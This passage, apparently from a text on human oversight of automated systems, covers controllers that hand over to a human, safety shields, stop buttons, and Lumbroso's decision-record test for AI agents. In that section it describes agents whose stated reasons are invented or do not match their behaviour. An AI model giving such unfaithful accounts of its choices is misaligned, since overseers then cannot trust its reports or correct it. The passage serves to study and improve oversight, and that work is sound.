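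1. Draw the counterstrategy as a graph. Mark the states where the system has no legal move left and those where the environment can trap it in a loop forever.
2. Set aside the marked states and all states less than T steps away from them.
3. Among the remaining moves of the environment, find the cheapest set that cuts every route from the start to a failure. A move costs more if it is more likely to lead to failure, or if the person would have to stay in charge for longer.
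4. Synthesise a controller on the assumption that the environment never makes these moves.
5. Run a monitor beside it that calls the person as soon as the environment makes one.

In the main example, a self-driving car has to keep another car in sight while a third car may cut in between them. With T = 1, the tool found three combinations of moves by the other two cars, all from the starting position, that should trigger a call to the driver.

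T is counted in steps, so a fast controller needs a large T. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds for drivers. A controller that runs twenty times a second, like one version of the Lego forklift's, would need T = 50 to allow for 2.5 seconds. The method also requires every possible failure to be at least T steps from the start.

Calls for human help are not always rare. In a smaller example, the system may act only while a signal x is on, and it must act infinitely often. The specification assumes that the environment switches x off infinitely often, but the tool adds a contradictory assumption that x never goes off after the first step. If the environment behaves as originally assumed, the monitor is certain to call a person, and the controller's own guarantee never applies to a complete run. An engineer should check for such a contradiction before saying that the controller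 will need help only occasionally.

The proof also does not cover what happens after the handover. Li and colleagues let the human operator respond in any way, and they only sketch how control might return to the machine. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* advises scepticism about assumptions on any component whose work a human operator does, and T is such an assumption. A driver who is watching the road may brake within a second, but one who was reading must first find out where the other cars are. Bainbridge's argument implies that the second kind of driver will be more common if the controller works well.

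### Stop buttons and shields

Anyone can use a stop button on the arbiter without understanding the arbiter, because stopping it only leaves the printer idle. On a drone, a stop button may cut the motors in mid-air, so the supervisor has to know whether the drone is flying before she presses it. She also has to notice that something is wrong, which takes at least a rough idea of what the machine should be doing.

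A shield is a small program that sits between a controller and the world and corrects any output that would lead to a violation of a safety property, so the supervisor doesn't have to notice the output first. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018. To build a shield, a tool starts with the states that violate the property and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force a violation. While the system runs, the shield allows an output if it keeps the system out of all these states, and otherwise replaces it. A shield for a robot that needs two metres to brake would therefore intervene at least two metres before the wall.

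The controller behind the shield can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the shield's guarantee depends only on the safety rule and a model of how the world responds. This is a strong argument that a system can be safe without being comprehensible.

With a shield, the supervisor can get by with less understanding, but whoever writes the shield's rules still needs to understand what the system must do. The faulty arbiter from the section on monitoring, for example, switched on both grants at step 6. A shield that enforced only mutual exclusion would have switched one of them off. If it always switched off g2, process 2 would have kept waiting, although it had been waiting since step 4. A shield that also enforced the one-step deadline would have switched on g2 at step 5, but an engineer would have had to think of that deadline first.

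Without a deadline, "process 2 eventually gets a grant" is a liveness property, which no shield can enforce. Frequent corrections can also hide that the controller is getting worse. To address this, an engineer can have the shield log each correction and check the log when corrections become more frequent.

A supervisor can also understand a system without being able to control it. A department head who knows the arbiter's table by heart can predict every grant, but she can't intervene if the panel is in a locked room. A driver asked to take over one step before a collision may see exactly what is about to happen but be unable to prevent it. The operational explainability that some software teams aim for has the same limit, since it helps only after something has gone wrong. The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act covers both understanding and control.

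### Approving an output and understanding it

In many current systems, the supervisor can only approve or reject what an agent proposes. Her mental model can then pass the full-control test if it contains little more than the fact that both options are always available. Passing shows that she can operate the approval panel, but not whether she can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

Lumbroso argues that calls for "human oversight" often blur this difference. Some coding agents, for example, ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. A quick approval can still be sound, because the person may have read the reasons beforehand. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning the person would have approved anything.

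To make approvals easier to check, Lumbroso proposes that an agent record five things for every important choice: the options, its recommendation, the reasons, its confidence, and what would have changed the decision. For the printer service, the agent might write, "I chose first come, first served over strict alternation because both departments send short jobs. If one department sent much longer jobs, I would alternate." A reviewer can test the claim in the last sentence.

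In the test, someone who took no part in the work first reads the record and predicts how various changes would affect the choice. For example, the choice should flip if department 2 starts sending 200-page jobs, but stay the same if only the colour of the status page changes. The same version of the model then gets the original request without the record, once unchanged and once with each change. If the model's choices match the predictions, the record has passed the test. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, because the agent may have invented the condition, or its behaviour may vary from run to run.

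The second part of the test is meant to catch an agent whose reasons sound convincing but don't describe what it does. Passing this part doesn't show that the agent's choice was good, because an agent that consistently chose a bad queueing rule for the reason it gave would also pass.

Lumbroso illustrates the problem of unexplained decisions with a study of Virginia's courts by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges saw a recommendation, based on a risk score, to consider alternatives to prison for some offenders. They could follow or ignore it without giving a reason, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. They gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. A judge decided every case, but the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together. As Lumbroso acknowledges, the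 study doesn't show that written reasons would have reduced the disparity, and people can invent reasons for a decision they have already made.

So far, little evidence supports the proposal. Lumbroso describes three projects of his own in which he delegated work to AI systems this way, and he calls them illustrations because he did not compare the method with ordinary instructions. In one, he supervised the building of a mobile app without reading its code. He could check whether each screen served its purpose. He could also read and question the reasons for the technical choices, but someone else would have had to verify them.

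The test also checks only the record, and the supervisor may have approved the choice without opening that record. A team can check her understanding too by asking her to predict what the model will do before it runs again. If she expects the 200-page jobs to make no difference, she didn't understand what she approved, however good the record is. Lumbroso would apply the test to a sample of decisions at regular intervals, so her predictions would take a few minutes each time.
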